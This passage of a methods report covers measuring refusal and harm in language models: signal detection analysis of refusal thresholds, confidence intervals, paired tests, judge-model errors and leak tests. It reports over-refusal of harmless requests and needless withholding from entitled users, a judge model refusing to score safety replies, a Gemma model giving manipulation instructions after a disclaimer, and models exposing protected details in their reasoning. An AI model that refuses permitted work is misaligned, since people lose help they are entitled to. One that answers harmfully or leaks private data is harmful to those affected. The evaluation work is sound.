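The severity assigned to each error is a guess, so it helps to calculate how far it would have to change to reverse the choice. Version B becomes the better chatbot if a harmful answer is more than about 53 times as bad as a needless refusal. Version B remains the better records assistant unless a leaked record is less serious than a needless refusal.

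That second result leaves out requests from people who are entitled to the records. If there are 2,000 of these requests and B's rate of wrongly refusing them is 15 percentage points higher than A's, this adds 300 needless refusals to B's disadvantage. B is then the better choice only if a leak is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless refusal.

### Trade-offs across models and within one model

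*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* audited 21 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all above the small range. On OR-Bench, over-refusal and harmful output were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), whereas a trade-off would tend to produce a negative correlation. Some models did fit a trade-off. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and gave harmful answers to 29.7%. But Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.8% and 0.2%), and Airavata-7B, an Indian model, did badly on both (40.7% and 11.7%).

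Data from only 21 models can't support the study's conclusion that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful requests. The 95% interval for the correlation between the two runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. The result also depends heavily on Airavata, since the published rates of the other 20 models have a correlation of −0.40.

Other studies found a close relationship. Deniz and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.84 between safety on harmful prompts and over-refusal across 24 models, and Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates. Deniz and colleagues selected prompts on which models disagreed, whereas ten of the 21 models in the audit gave harmful answers to under 1% of the toxic prompts, which leaves little variation to correlate.

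Even a correlation of exactly zero across models would be compatible with a trade-off within each model during training. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, separates the two effects. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(97.5%) = 1.96. Then

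d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

Discriminability, d′, measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The threshold, c, is lower when the model refuses more readily. The table shows two hypothetical models, each with a higher and a lower threshold.

| Model | d′ | c | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 3 | 0.5 | 84% | 2% |
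| Good judge | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% |
| Poor judge | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 11% |
| Poor judge | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% |

Lowering the threshold makes either model refuse more harmful and harmless requests. But across all four rows, more over-refusal is correlated with slightly fewer refusals of harmful requests, because the poor judge does worse on both. Comparing finished models mixes the effect of the threshold with the effect of the model's judgement, so the comparison can't be used to predict what further training will do to any one model.

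*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found both effects in 13 models. Discriminability differed greatly between the models, but changing the system prompt mainly moved the threshold. In every model, the threshold was lower with prompts that stressed refusing (0.30 on average) than with prompts that stressed answering (0.55 on average). For a model with d′ = 2.4, about average for the experiment, lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also lowered the threshold but did not reliably improve discriminability.

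Their labels are imperfect, since the automatic judge agreed with a human rater on only 68.6% of 105 replies. In the Arabic experiment by Zbib and colleagues, DPO mostly lowered Llama-3-8B's threshold, and a stricter system prompt might have achieved much the same without any training. DPO could still affect discriminability more than a prompt does, because it changes the model's weights. Developers should therefore also test the starting model with a stricter system prompt, to check that DPO adds something.

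### How much a small test can show

A model that refuses 15 of 16 harmful requests seems safer than one that refuses 12 of 16. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain these rates are. For an observed rate p on n prompts, the 95% interval is

[ p + k²/(2n) ± k · √( p(1 − p)/n + k²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + k²/n ), with k = 1.96

The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 72% to 99% for a result of 15 out of 16, and from about 51% to 90% for 12 out of 16. The intervals overlap so much that the test hardly distinguishes the two models.

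The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ), works badly for rates near 0% or 100%. It would give the first model an upper limit of 106%, and it has zero width when a model makes no errors. The audit of 21 models lists several harmful output rates on OR-Bench as 0.00% ± 0.00, but the Wilson interval for no harmful answers to 600 prompts extends to 0.6%. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of 0.16% is about one harmful answer in 600 prompts, yet a strict Pareto comparison would count it as worse than zero.

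Menezes and colleagues enlarged their set of harmful prompts to 218 for this reason. Their final model refused 97.2% of them (interval 94.1% to 98.7%), well above the interval for the best competing model (64.3% to 76.3%).

### Comparing models on the same prompts

If two models answer the same prompts, a paired test can often detect smaller differences than an unpaired one. McNemar's test is a paired test that uses only the prompts that exactly one model refuses. If the models had the same refusal rate, either model would be equally likely to be the one that refused each of these prompts.

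With only 16 prompts, even a paired test can't show a significant difference between 15 refusals and 12. In the most favourable case, the model with 15 refusals declines every prompt the other declines, plus three more. Three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four, so p = 0.25. Even if every difference is in the same direction, the models have to differ on at least six prompts for p to fall below 0.05.

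If one model refuses 190 of 200 prompts and another refuses 180, a test that treats the two sets of replies as unrelated gives p = 0.06. A paired test gives p = 0.01 if 12 prompts get a refusal only from the first model and 2 only from the second, but p = 0.10 if the split is 20 and 10, although the refusal rates are the same in both cases. A paired test therefore needs both models' labels for every prompt, not just the totals.

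Comparing many models or rates also makes it more likely that at least one difference is a fluke. Menezes and colleagues compared their final model with four rivals and used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter p-value thresholds when there are more comparisons. With four, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. All four differences in refusals of harmful requests were significant after the correction. For over-refusal, only the difference from Tucano-2b4 was significant (p = 0.002).

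A high p-value does not show that two models are equal. The Portuguese model and Tucano2-qwen refused the same number of harmless prompts, so McNemar's test gives p = 1. But the 95% interval for the difference between their over-refusal rates runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points.

In a Pareto comparison, a developer has to show that no rate got worse. One solution is to set the largest acceptable deterioration before testing, then require the confidence interval for the difference to exclude anything larger. If two models differ on 10% of the prompts, with each model doing worse on half of those, ruling out a deterioration of 3 percentage points takes about 430 prompts, and ruling out 2 points takes about 960.

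None of these calculations accounts for randomness in training. A second run with a different random seed can produce a model with different rates, and a developer who trains each version only once cannot detect this by adding test prompts.

### Errors in the labels

Large samples do not correct for wrong labels. An automatic search found no refusal phrase in 6 of the final Portuguese model's 218 replies to harmful requests, but Menezes and colleagues confirmed only one of the six as a real failure and left another unexplained. Counting all six as harmful would give a rate of 2.8%, but the true rate among these replies was 0.5% or 0.9%, depending on the unexplained reply.

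Reading only the apparent failures corrects errors in one direction, because a reply that contains a refusal phrase and then gives harmful instructions would still be among the 212 counted as refusals. Deniz and colleagues found replies of roughly this kind from Gemma-3-27B. In one, the model gave a strong disclaimer and then explained how to manipulate a colleague.

Matching by meaning has the same weakness if it covers only the opening of a reply. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the beginning of each reply with standard refusals and counts any close match as over-refusal, so an apology followed by a full answer would count. This method would probably also miss some refusals that give only reasons, like those Kim and Kim used in training.

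*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more careful procedure. The researchers collected common refusal phrases from the replies, confirmed by hand which ones each model used to refuse, and classified about 72% of the replies this way. Each model then sorted the rest into compliance, refusal and partial refusal. A small model would judge its own replies poorly, so a larger one should do this sorting.

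Judge models can also refuse to score replies. In a separate test of answer quality, the judge that Menezes and colleagues used refused to score any reply to two of the six safety prompts. The software left these prompts out of the average without warning, and the researchers found the same gap in eight earlier sets of results. Prompts that a judge refuses may be among the most important in a safety test, so a person or another judge should score the replies to them.

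Judges also disagree much more about harm than about refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* used two judges, whose measurements of over-refusal had a correlation of 0.99 across models, but whose measurements of harmful output had a correlation of only 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B on a hate-speech test, the harmful output rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

To check the judges, a researcher read 50 cases in which they disagreed and reported agreeing with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. The researcher's label can't match both judges' labels when those differ, so the two counts should total at most 50. The check must have used looser categories or included cases without a real disagreement, which makes it weak evidence about which judge to trust.

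Harm ratings alone can hide refusals. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had people rate replies from large models on a five-point harm scale, with refusals and harmless answers both in the lowest category. Claude models were rated least harmful but refused most often. Ford and colleagues recommend treating refusal as a separate outcome.

Preference accuracy can't replace any of these counts. It was nearly perfect in one of the Portuguese DPO runs, but the model refused none of the harmful test requests.

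Leak tests that search for exact strings miss some leaks and report others falsely. In one example from Deniz and colleagues, the protected telephone number was 5374005643 and the model wrote 537-400-5643, so the search reported no leak. In another, a Qwen3.5 model named the protected details in its visible reasoning and then replaced them with placeholders in its answer. The search reported a leak, but a judge model that assessed the whole response did not.

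The right label in the second case depends on whether users can see the reasoning. For Qwen3.5-4B, the leak rate was 93.4% by exact search and 86.4% by the judge. Changing the method also narrowed the gap between the two small Gemma models from 5.9 points to 2.2. Removing spaces and punctuation before searching would catch the telephone number, but a judge or a person still has to look for details the model has paraphrased.

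### A minimal reporting protocol

A rate measured on 400 prompts has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the rate is 10%, and about 5 points if it is 50%.

| Test set | Minimum size | Rates to report |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain and adversarial | 400 | Refusals, harmful answers, evasive answers |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 400 | Full refusals, partial refusals, helpful answers |
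| Ordinary requests | 200 | Refusals, helpful answers |
| Requests for protected facts from people not entitled to them | 400 | Leaks over all replies and over non-refusals |
| Requests for the same facts from people who are entitled | 400 | Needless withholding |
| Secrets used in training, and similar unused ones | 100 of each | Extraction rate, membership inference |

The safe questions in XSTest and a sample from OR-Bench can supply the second set, and the 600 toxic prompts in OR-Bench can supply part of the first. None of the test prompts should appear in the training data. Developers should also use separate prompts to choose the learning rate or the best checkpoint, because the best result from many comparisons on one test will be partly due to luck.

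Each training method needs at least three runs with different seeds, and five would be better. The report should give the rates for every run as well as the average. It should also give rates for the starting model, the same model with a stricter system prompt and, if SFT came before DPO, the SFT version. All of them should use the chat format that the model was trained on and the same generation settings.

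To check for evasive answers, someone should read 100 randomly chosen replies to harmful requests from each version and compare them with the automatic labels. Even if all 100 labels are right, the true error rate could be almost 4%. Harmful answers are often rarer than that, so that person should also read every reply that the judge marks as harmful. The rate of helpful answers to ordinary requests is another check, because it will fall if a model starts to write nonsense.

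Developers should publish the label for each prompt and list any prompts that the judge refused to score. Other people can then run paired tests and weight the rates to fit their own use of the model.
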